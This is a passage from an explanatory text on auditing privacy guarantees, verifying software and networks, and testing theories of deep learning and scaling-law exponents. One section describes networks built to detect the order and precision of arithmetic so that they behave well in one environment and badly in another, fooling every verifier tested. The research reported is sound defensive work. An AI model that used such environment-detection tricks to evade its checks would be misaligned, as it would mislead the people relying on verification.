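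However, the auditor has only measured these rates on a sample. With 100 models trained on each dataset, the attack would have guessed "member" correctly 20 times and wrongly once. At 95% confidence, the TPR could then be as low as 12.7% and the FPR as high as 5.4%, which implies only that ε is at least 0.84. This is consistent with the claimed value of 1. With 1,000 models on each dataset and the same observed rates, the limits are 17.6% and 1.8%, so ε is at least 2.3 and the claim is false. With 100 models on each dataset, even an attack that never made a mistake could not show an ε above 3.3, so audits of this kind require training many models.

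### An implementation that failed its audit

In 2022 Timothy Stevens and colleagues published Backpropagation Clipping, a private training method. Their code trained a network to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST with a claimed ε of 0.21 at a δ of 0.00001, about 30 times better than the state of the art. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the method in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022). They took an image from the MNIST test set, gave it a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in its corner, and added it to the training data. They then guessed that a model had been trained on this image whenever its loss on the image was below 2.64.

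Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models with the image and 100,000 without it. The attack guessed "member" for 4,922 of the first group and 174 of the second. If ε had been 0.21, 174 false positives would have allowed at most about 216 true positives. After accounting for sampling error, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, with less than a one-in-ten-billion probability that chance explained the result. They calculated that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claimed 0.21 at 99% confidence.

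The auditors had chosen the image from 25 candidates and tuned the threshold of 2.64 in preliminary runs, so they discarded the models from those runs and trained new ones for the test.

The error arose because the code averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 images, dividing each image's influence by 4,096, before it clipped the result. One image could therefore still shift the gradient by the full clipping limit. But the code divided by 4,096 again when it calculated how much noise to add, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began to correct the noise, which makes the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier cases of very similar mistakes. They recommend checking that the gradient of a whole batch is never longer than the batch size times the largest shift that one example can cause, which would have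 caught this mistake.

A failed attack would not have shown that the code was private, because another image or a better attack might still succeed. The definition covers every pair of datasets and every attack, so one success is enough to refute the claim. An audit that finds no violation can still limit how far the proved ε exceeds the true one. If the proof applies to the code, the true ε lies between the audited lower bound and the proved upper bound, but without a proof there is no upper bound.

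### Audits with two training runs, one or none

Training a large language model 200,000 times to check its privacy is infeasible. Nasr and colleagues reduced the number of runs to two by using knowledge of how DP-SGD adds noise. They observed every update during training, so one run supplied many observations. They also estimated how often rare outcomes occur from the common ones, just as someone who knows that heights follow a normal curve can estimate the share of very tall people from a small sample.

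The second step can make a large difference. In the example above, a TPR of 20% at an FPR of 1% showed that ε was at least 3. If the attacker's evidence follows a normal curve both with and without the extra example, the same two rates place the curves about 1.5 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an ε of about 7 at the same δ. This estimate is higher because most of the privacy loss is in outcomes too rare for the attack to have measured. However, it depends on the assumption of normal curves, so a bug that changed the shape of the noise could make it wrong.

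With this method, Nasr and colleagues found bugs that earlier audits had missed. On ordinary datasets, their estimates of ε came close to the proved value when the auditor could see every update, so the bound proved for DP-SGD is nearly tight against an attacker with that access. If the attacker sees only the finished model, a low estimate could mean either that less information leaks or that the attack was weak.

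*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) replaces many training runs with many test examples, known as canaries. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains one model and then guesses the results of the flips, with the option to skip hard ones. If δ is zero, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). For an ε of ln 3 this is 3/4, the same as the chance of a true answer in the survey. Steinke and colleagues proved that a high number of correct guesses is no more likely than it would be if the guesses were independent and each had this maximum chance of being right.

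For an ε of 1, the maximum chance of a correct guess is 73.1%. If the claim holds, an auditor making 1,000 guesses would get more than 770 right at most 5% of the time, so a score of 800 would refute it. Steinke and colleagues ran a test on CIFAR-10 in which they could see the updates during training. They showed that ε was at least 1.8, compared with a proved upper limit of 4. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

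The canaries all influence the same model, so the effect of one can obscure the effect of another. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) and *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) study how much an auditor can learn from a single run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) tries to improve the guesses when the auditor sees only the finished model. It uses a statistical method that can set a different threshold for each example, which helps because some examples are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on them.

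All of these audits need control over the training data, which an outsider examining a released model does not have. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) instead compares known members of the training set with known non-members. It likens the earlier audits to randomised trials and its own to an observational study, in which the two groups may also differ in other ways. If the members are news articles from 2024 and the non-members are from 2026, an attack can tell them apart by topic even if the model leaks nothing. The method corrects for such differences, but a refutation of the guarantee is then only as reliable as the correction.

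### Certificates that fail because of rounding

A system that adds the right amount of noise can also leak information, because computers round numbers. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed this for a standard method of adding noise to a statistic. The noise came from a finite list of rounded numbers, so some noisy results were possible for one true answer and impossible for another. Anyone who saw such a result could rule out any dataset with the second answer, whatever ε the proof gave.

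Certificates for neural networks have the same weakness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a trained network that a verifier had declared robust and searched efficiently for inputs that proved the verifier wrong. They also constructed networks that made a second verifier give false results.

Many networks round numbers to about seven significant digits as they compute, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 from that result gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The order of additions can differ between processors and software versions, so the output of a neuron that computes this sum can indicate which machine is running the network. Someone could use that neuron to make the network behave well in one environment and badly in another.

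Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic in this way, and used them to fool every verifier they tested. Some of these verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations and correctly bound what the network would output in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results. Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the rounded output is computationally much harder.

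How much rounding error matters depends on who made the network. The output of the two-neuron network in the previous section never falls below 0.25, so a rounding error in the seventh digit cannot make it negative. A developer who trains an ordinary network and certifies it with a similar margin faces little risk from rounding. A buyer whose supplier has a reason to cheat faces more risk and should insist on a certificate that covers the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network.

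### Bugs at the edge of verified software

Ordinary software can violate its guarantees even when it has a machine-checked proof. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. All of them were outside the verified protocols, mostly in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system. The proofs had assumed that this code behaved correctly.

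kirancodes.me reports a similar pattern in a file-compression library with Lean proofs. Claude attacked the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether any of them cause a crash. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. It also found a way to make the program stop working. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), both bugs were outside what the proofs covered, and the library's own code had no memory errors.

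One remedy is to prove more of the system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs, developed with the company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software. Compiled code is the list of instructions that a processor executes, so these proofs do not have to assume that the compiler is free of bugs. Anthropic turned existing fuzz tests into formal properties, Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

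EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points, the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so no amount of fuzzing could have established this. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, but the project took only a few weeks.

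Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The libraries containing these bugs had already been through one of the largest testing programmes in existence.

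The guarantee covers a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in, running with a fixed amount of memory on a modelled version of Linux. It doesn't cover code that the fuzz tests never call, bugs that produce a wrong answer without a crash, or faults in real hardware. Where Claude had to patch a library, the proof applies only to the patched version.

The proofs also concern programs compiled for RISC-V processors, whereas most servers and desktop computers use x86, whose instructions are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof of a Linux process running an x86 program from start to finish. This brings the guarantee closer to the machines people use, but the proof covers one program so far.

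A specification still needs testing even when code has been proved to follow it. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard version, behaves. To check that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the differences, which would number about 850, were all known edge cases.

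## Deriving a prediction that could prove a theory wrong

An auditor knows what to look for when checking a guarantee, because a guarantee is an explicit claim about what a system will not do. Before an experiment can test an explanatory theory of why networks learn as they do, a reader has to work out which results the theory rules out.

### From a theory to a test

The papaya learner is simple enough to show the steps. Suppose the newcomer always returns the smallest rectangle containing every tasty papaya in the sample, and that colour and softness vary continuously and independently. If the island's tasty papayas fill a rectangle, the average true error after m papayas is about 4/m, because each of the learned rectangle's four sides falls slightly short of the true edge and adds about 1/m to the error.

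The tester first separates definitions, theorems and empirical hypotheses. "True error" is a definition, the value 4/m follows from a theorem, and the claim that tasty papayas on this island fill a rectangle is an empirical hypothesis that could be false.

The next step is to set any free parameters. This theory has none, but a theory that predicted only c/m, with c unknown, would need one measurement to set c and others to test the formula. The tester should also measure the theory's inputs separately from the test, for example by checking on other papayas that colour and softness vary independently.

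The tester then writes down the prediction and the result that would refute the theory. With 400 papayas the predicted error is 1%, so the tester might count an average error outside 0.8% to 1.2% over 50 newcomers as a failure. It also helps to name a rival theory that predicts a different error. If the tasty papayas filled an oval, the rectangle would include papayas in its corners that aren't tasty, and the error would level off well above 1%.

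Some predictions exclude much more than others:

| Prediction | For the papayas | A result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of an effect | The error falls with more papayas | The error rises |
| Shape of a curve | The error falls as a power of m | The error levels off |
| Exponent | The error falls as 1/m | Twice the papayas cut the error by only a third |
| Full curve with its constants | The error is 4/m | The error is 3% at 200 papayas |

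Almost every theory of learning predicts that more data helps, so confirming that it does is a weak test of any one theory. A prediction of the full learning curve, with no fitted constants, could be wrong at every point, so agreement with it is much stronger evidence.

### Blaming an auxiliary assumption

Suppose the newcomers' average error is 3% instead of 1%. A defender of the theory could save it by giving up an auxiliary assumption, such as that the fruit was sound or that the tasters were careful, and might be right to do so.

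In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test for whether such a repair is legitimate. A repair is progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of the new predictions come true. It is degenerating if it only accounts for the failure. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unseen planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and in 1915 general relativity explained the anomaly without it.

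Lakatos set no deadline, so a defender can always hope that the next repair will succeed. The test is therefore better for judging a theory's record than for deciding when to abandon it.

### The information bottleneck account

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby offered an explanation of why deep networks generalise. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. A layer's activity carries 12 bits about the input if it identifies which of 4,096 equally likely inputs the network received, and one bit if it only halves the possibilities.

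Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on 12-bit inputs, 50 times from different random starts. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the correct label. Over thousands of further passes, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this loss compression and drew three empirical hypotheses from it: that deep networks in general go through a compression phase, that compression causes good generalisation, and that compression is caused by the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of examples.

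Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested all three and traced the compression to the way Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had measured information. Their networks used the tanh function, which keeps every neuron's output between −1 and 1. In exact arithmetic, different inputs almost always produce different activity in such a layer, so it keeps all 12 bits throughout training. To get a number that could change, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins. The number of bins is a free parameter of the measurement, not a property of the network.

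A single neuron with output tanh(wx) shows the effect when its input x follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. With w = 1, the outputs spread almost evenly over the 30 bins and carry about 4.9 bits of information about x. With w = 10, about 87% of the outputs fall into the two end bins, and the binned output carries only 2.0 bits. As w grows further, the information in the binned output approaches one bit. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information falls even though the exact output still determines x. ReLU has no upper limit, so large outputs don't pile up in an end bin.

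This led Saxe and colleagues to the rival prediction that changing the activation function would remove the compression. They first reproduced the original result with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer.

They tested the role of randomness by removing it, computing every step from the whole training set. The tanh networks compressed as before. Compression was also neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. Some networks without nonlinear functions generalised well but never compressed, while tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted.

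Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the paper's public review, under the title "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby objected that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information, and gave an example of a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, later cited several studies that had found compression in ReLU networks, some with new estimators. That work also cites studies in which compression depended on the starting weights or appeared only when training penalised large weights.

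The objection about estimation was a legitimate repair by Lakatos's test, because it implied that better measurements would reveal compression. Lorenzen and colleagues tested this by training networks whose neurons could take only 256 values, which let them calculate the information exactly. On the original task, tanh networks compressed in the last hidden layer and the output layer, while ReLU networks compressed only in the output layer. A network for handwritten digits showed slight compression in its ReLU layers, but it passed everything through two neurons and reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers lost almost no information.

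Lorenzen and colleagues also found that using 30 bins gave impossible estimates for ReLU networks. Some estimates implied that a later layer contained more information about the label than an earlier one, which violates a theorem called the data processing inequality.

The exact results refute the claim that deep networks in general go through a compression phase, and the full-batch experiment shows that compression does not need randomness. The evidence for the claim about generalisation is not much stronger. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) found that compression went with higher accuracy in some experiments and lower accuracy in others, with strong correlations in both directions.

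Defenders have continued to repair the theory. *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (Cao, Khan and Cheng, 2023) adds an "auxiliary function" that lets the theory also explain why networks with linear activations don't compress. Saxe and colleagues had already published that result, so under Lakatos's test, explaining it doesn't count in the theory's favor. Correctly predicting which untested networks will compress would count. The bounds in earlier sections use a different idea, compressing the weights into a short description, and these experiments don't count against it.

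### Learning curves from the neural tangent kernel

A more successful theory starts by replacing the network with a simpler one. If the parameters θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, the output is approximately linear in them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here ∇f is the list of how much the output changes with each parameter. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), measures how strongly a training step on input x′ changes the output at x. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that, under a common way of scaling the weights, the kernel stays fixed during training in the limit of infinite width. Training on squared error with small steps then gives the same answer as kernel regression, an older method that theorists can analyse.

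*Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) used methods from statistical physics to calculate the average error of this regression. The kernel splits any target function into independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that sets how easily the network learns it. For noiseless labels and a perfect fit to n training examples, the network learns a fraction

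Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

of each pattern, where κ takes the value that makes all the fractions add up to n. If vᵢ² is the squared size of pattern i in the target, then

expected squared error = Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² / (1 − ΣLᵢ²/n).

Suppose that 10 patterns have an eigenvalue of 1, another 990 have an eigenvalue of 0.01, and there are 100 training examples. Then κ is about 0.099, and the network learns 91% of each strong pattern but only 9% of each weak one. The expected error is 1% of the target's total squared size if the target contains only strong patterns, and 99% if it contains only weak ones. The formula therefore predicts different errors for the same network on an easy target and a hard one, which a bound calculated from the network's size alone can't do.

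This predicts the full curve with no fitted constants. The eigenvalues come from the architecture and the inputs, but measuring the vᵢ requires labels. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) compared the predicted curves with kernel regression and with trained two-layer networks of 4,000 hidden units. The networks differed from kernel regression when there were few training examples. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced the gap, which suggests that random starting weights caused part of it.

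The theory's larger failure is that ordinary networks often need less data than it predicts. Simon and colleagues attribute this to feature learning, in which the network adapts its internal representations to the task, something a fixed kernel does not allow.

A 200-neuron network trained to imitate a three-neuron one illustrates when the kernel theory applies. With the network's output multiplied by 30, the weights hardly moved during training, although the loss fell. With the output multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three neurons. The theory suits only the first case. A researcher can find out which case applies by measuring the kernel before and after training, instead of guessing which assumption failed. Reducing the output scale should also make the theory less accurate, which is the kind of new prediction Lakatos asked for.

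### Learning rates that transfer across widths

The learning rate is the size of each training step, and finding the best one for a large model by trial and error takes a lot of compute. The maximal update parameterisation (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, is a set of scaling rules that should let developers find it on a small model instead.

In a network of width n, a hidden neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights start out random, with a typical size of 1/√n, so the terms largely cancel and the sum is typically about 1. Adam then moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. These changes are coordinated with the inputs, so they all push the sum the same way and change it by about nη. The main rule is therefore that η has to shrink as 1/n to keep that change the same at every width, as *Hyperparameter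 Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) describes. A rate of 0.001 at width 256 becomes about 0.00003 at width 8,192. Under another rule, the output weights start at about 1/n instead of 1/√n, which forces the hidden layers to change during training.

The theory predicts an exponent of −1 but not the constant in front. Developers still have to find that constant on the small model, and its best value should then be the same at every width. If the best value drifts steadily as the width grows, the prediction has failed. Simon and colleagues show results for transformers of several widths trained on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider without the scaling rules, but stayed nearly the same with them.

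The derivation shows only that training steps have a sensible size in very wide networks, which doesn't imply that the best learning rate stabilizes at widths people use. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) closes this gap for deep linear networks. According to *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), a proof for general networks is still missing, and small width-dependent effects can accumulate over a long training run.

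Results in practice are also mixed. *LpWM* (2026), which applied the rules to models that learn to predict their surroundings, found that the learning rate transferred with occasional exceptions. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) reports a clear instability when transferring it to large networks. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that transfer works mainly early in training, and that extending it requires adjusting weight decay, the steady shrinking of the weights.

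Defenders of μP can answer any single exception by saying that the small model wasn't wide enough. That may be true, but until the theory gives a minimum width, they can say the same about every failure. μP is still a well-supported rule of thumb for developers, and a trial at one or two intermediate widths is a cheap precaution before an expensive run.

### Learning mechanics and the case for worst-case bounds

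Simon and colleagues see results like these as the beginnings of a "learning mechanics", a theory that would predict the average behaviour of networks as mechanics predicts the motion of objects. They set seven requirements for it. The theory should be fundamental, starting from the actual training procedure; mathematical, making quantitative statements; and predictive, making claims that simple, repeatable experiments support. It should also be comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights together; intuitive enough to give insight; useful to engineers, for example by reducing trial and error; and humble, which means stating where it stops working.

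Existing theories meet only some of these requirements. The kernel theory predicts whole learning curves but leaves out feature learning. μP is useful to engineers, but it doesn't predict how well the trained model will perform.

Admitting that a theory will sometimes fail can also weaken it. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for simplicity. That is reasonable if theorists state the limits before the experiment, but if they set them afterwards, they can dismiss any counterexample as handcrafted.

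Much of the programme depends on Simon and colleagues' Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one. On this view, a small network saves computation but generally performs worse because of its size. They say the hypothesis would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nobody could obtain in any other way. They deserve credit for naming a refuting result, but this one would be very hard to establish, because no experiment can rule out every other way of getting the benefit. They acknowledge that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise. A more testable version would specify a task and a rate, for example that the loss at width n exceeds its infinite-width value by an amount proportional to 1/n.

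With 201 papayas, the average-case theory predicts an error of 2%, while the earlier worst-case theorem guarantees an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. The 2% figure is a better forecast, but it relies on an extra assumption. The theorem applies to every population that some rectangle classifies perfectly, whereas the prediction also requires colour and softness to vary independently.

Some worst-case generalization bounds take training into account by covering only the parameter values that training visits. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux and Marcus, 2026) reviews these bounds, which can be informative where bounds over all possible values are vacuous.

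The strongest argument for worst-case bounds is that averages can hide harm. A developer who uses μP to choose a learning rate can tolerate an occasional wrong prediction, because it will usually show up in the training loss. A hospital that promises patients privacy can't rely on an average, because the average leak could be tiny while one patient's record is fully exposed.

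## Testing a predicted scaling exponent

Several groups have predicted the exponents in neural scaling laws for data, model size and compute. Their predictions disagree, so experiments should be able to eliminate some of them. But the measured exponent depends heavily on how the experimenter fits the curve.

### How the irreducible loss distorts an exponent

For data, the usual formula is

L = L₀ + A·D^(−α),

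where L is the loss on new data, D is the number of training examples or tokens, and α is the scaling exponent. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large D became. In language some loss always remains, because writers often have several reasonable choices for the next word. The rest, L − L₀, is the excess loss. If α is 0.3, ten times as much data leaves 10^(−0.3), or half, of the excess.

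On a graph with logarithmic axes, the excess loss forms a straight line with slope −α. But experimenters measure L, not the excess, and usually have to estimate L₀ from the same curve. Suppose the true excess is D^(−0.3), so it falls from 0.126 at a thousand examples to 0.016 at a million. An experimenter who sets L₀ too low by 0.01 will calculate that it falls from 0.136 to 0.026, which gives an exponent of 0.24. Setting L₀ too high by 0.01 gives an exponent of 0.43.

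The experimenter who got 0.24 may not notice the mistake, because the points bend only slightly and a straight line passes within about 4% of all of them. But extrapolating the line to a billion examples gives a loss 0.005 above the assumed L₀, less than half the true figure of 0.012.

The fitted exponent also depends on which training set sizes are included in the fit. Losses from very small training sets often don't yet follow a power law, and with very large ones the size of the model may stop the loss from falling further. An experimenter has good reason to drop both kinds of point, but if they choose the cut-offs after seeing the slope, they can move the exponent towards the value they hoped for.

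A formula with a free L₀ can also fit the data well with the wrong exponent. If the true excess loss falls as D^(−0.25), from 1 to 0.18 over a thousandfold range, a curve with an exponent of 1/3 and a suitable L₀ stays within about 0.03 of it. A "broken" power law, which changes slope at one or more fitted points, can follow almost any smooth falling curve, so a good fit of this kind is weak evidence for any theory.

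The usual confidence intervals describe only the random error that remains if the formula, the fitting range and any fixed value of L₀ are all correct. A better practice is to repeat the fit with every plausible L₀ and cut-off and report the full spread of exponents.

### The Chinchilla fit and its replication

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws with no irreducible loss term to the losses of language models, and found an exponent of 0.095 for data. They concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should each grow about 3.2 times. They trained a model called Chinchilla this way, and it outperformed a model four times its size that had used the same amount of compute.

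Hoffmann's team blamed the disagreement on the earlier study's learning-rate schedule, which did not match the length of each run. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both results and traced the gap to other causes. Kaplan's team had left out the computation in the network's last layer, used too long a warm-up for small models, and not tuned the optimiser separately for each model size. A confidence interval would not have revealed these problems, because they shifted the small models' results in a consistent direction.

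A separate problem is that an attempt to replicate Chinchilla's own fit gave a different exponent for data. One of Hoffmann's three methods fitted L = L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. The fit gave an L₀ of 1.69, with exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data points they read off a graph in the paper, and their best fit had an L₀ of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. Liu and Gore (2026) cite both data exponents in *Neural Scaling Universality*.

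Besiroglu's team also noticed that the original confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The DeepMind researchers later found that their fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit.

The error affected practical advice. If compute is proportional to N × D, the N that minimises the formula at a fixed budget C grows as C^(b/(a+b)). The original exponents make this C^0.45, and the corrected ones make it C^0.51, which agrees much better with Hoffmann's other two methods. At Chinchilla's own budget, the optimum is more than 60 tokens per parameter under the original formula and about 20 under the corrected one. Chinchilla was trained on 20.

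The corrected formula also shows how much the irreducible loss, L₀, matters for real models. For a very large model, the formula reduces to 1.82 + 2085/D^0.366. Fitting a plain power law to this curve between one billion and 100 billion tokens, as if L₀ were zero, would give an exponent of about 0.08 instead of 0.366. Exponents from studies that treat L₀ differently are therefore not comparable, and a theorist can't test a prediction against whichever published value matches it.

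### Exponents from dimension and from frequency

One early explanation, proposed by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan in 2020, derives the exponent from the dimension of the data. It assumes that inputs such as images, which have thousands of coordinates, lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, d. The typical distance between neighbours among D points on this surface is proportional to D^(−1/d). Bringing neighbours ten times closer takes 100 times as many points in two dimensions, but ten billion times as many in ten dimensions. If a network fills the gaps between examples with flat pieces, its error at a new point grows as the square of the distance to its neighbours. The squared error grows as the fourth power of that distance, so it falls as D increases, with an exponent of about 4/d.

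Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, extended this account by distinguishing the case above, where gaps between examples limit the network, from one where random variation between training sets limits it. In the second case, the exponent is 1 regardless of the dimension.

Sharma and Kaplan tested their formula severely, on artificial tasks whose dimension they could set. The formula is harder to test on language. An exponent of 0.185 would require a dimension of about 22, and one of 0.141 would require about 28, but text has no obvious surface whose dimension could be measured. Sharma and Kaplan estimated dimensions from the activity inside trained networks, so each estimate depends partly on the network whose behaviour it is supposed to explain.

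A second family of theories derives the exponent from how often a model needs each skill or fact. In a version that Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, the k-th most common skill appears with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), and the model learns a skill after seeing it a fixed number of times. After D tokens it has learned roughly the first D^(1/(1+a)) skills, and the rest contribute an excess loss proportional to D^(−a/(1+a)). If a is 0.5, the exponent is 1/3. Nobody has a complete list of skills with their frequencies, though, and if a researcher has to infer a from the learning curve, the exponent matches that curve by construction and the match doesn't test the theory.

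### An exponent from the statistics of text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive a scaling exponent from two measurable properties of a text. The theory covers data-limited training, in which the model is large enough and trains long enough that only the amount of text limits its performance.

The first property is how much a longer context helps. H_n is the conditional entropy, which is the lowest possible average loss for someone who predicts the next token from the previous n. It falls as n grows, towards a limit H_∞, and the theory assumes that the remaining gap shrinks as a power:

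H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

The second property is how fast the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. For every pair of tokens, Cagnetta and colleagues compared how often the second appears n places after the first with how often it would if the two were unrelated. These differences form a table, and the strength of its strongest pattern also falls as a power of n, n^(−β).

A model can only use a connection that it can detect. Frequencies counted from D tokens have random errors proportional to 1/√D, and at long distances the real pattern is weaker than this noise. The two are equal when n^(−β) = D^(−1/2), so the model can use context up to a horizon

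n* ∝ D^(1/(2β)).

The loss then has two parts. One is H at the horizon, the best possible loss for a model that can look back only n* tokens. The other comes from imperfect use of the tokens within the horizon. If the second part shrinks faster as data grows, the first soon dominates. Substituting the horizon into the formula for H_n gives an excess loss proportional to

(D^(1/(2β)))^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2β)), so α = γ/(2β).

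Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88. With ten times as much data, the horizon should grow by a factor of 10^0.57, or 3.7, and the excess loss should fall to 3.7^(−0.325), or 65%, of its previous value.

### The predictions and the collapse test

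The predicted exponents are 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for WikiText. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text and compared the learning curves with the predictions. The 95% confidence interval of the measured exponent overlapped the predicted range when the fit used up to the first 10 of 12 points on TinyStories, and up to all 8 on WikiText. The theory stops applying when the horizon approaches the longest context the model can read, so the last points might not fit.

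These results are impressive for a formula that uses nothing from the slope of the learning curve, but the error bars limit what they prove. Most of the uncertainty comes from β, which for WikiText is 0.94 ± 0.16. The two predicted exponents differ by 0.044, only about 1.6 times their combined standard error. The theory has therefore passed a test of the exponent's approximate size, but it has not yet clearly passed the more interesting test of whether it correctly predicts how much the exponent changes from one text to another.

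Cagnetta and colleagues say that their theory has no free parameters. Nothing in the formula is fitted to the learning curves, but they still had to make choices in measuring γ and β. In WikiText, the decay of correlations with distance changes slope at about 32 tokens, and they used only the part before the change because the horizon falls within that part. They also ignored a small peak at around ten tokens. They had to train language models to measure γ because there are far too many possible contexts to count directly. Different kinds of model, including some that are not transformers, gave consistent results, which suggests that γ is a property of the text and not of the network.

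A scaling collapse tests the theory in more detail. Cagnetta and colleagues split the loss by context length n, which gives a learning curve for each n. The theory predicts that these curves differ only in scale, so they should coincide once each curve's loss is multiplied by n^γ and its D is divided by n^(2β). For TinyStories, the curve for 16 tokens of context should match the curve for four tokens, but with losses about 1.6 times lower and amounts of data 11.5 times larger. The rescaled curves coincided for both texts. The match became visibly worse when the researchers moved β outside its error range, or γ much beyond its own. A wrong theory could produce the right slope by luck, but it would be less likely to align a whole family of curves.

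Unexpectedly, the curves of one model, a Llama-style transformer trained on TinyStories, lined up best with a β between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. Those values would imply an exponent between 0.23 and 0.27, but the model's overall learning curve was still compatible with 0.185. The theory uses a single β for both results, so it cannot yet explain this model, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave the discrepancy for future work. They judged the collapses by eye. A numerical measure of the distance between the rescaled curves would show how serious the discrepancy is.

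They also treated the irreducible loss, H_∞, as negligible, fitting γ to the losses and rescaling them without subtracting it. The prediction can still be compared with experiment, because ignoring the same H_∞ flattens both the decay with context and the learning curve. But the exponent may understate how fast the excess loss falls. For example, if the loss is 1.5 and H_∞ is 0.5, an apparent exponent of 0.185 corresponds to 0.28 for the excess.

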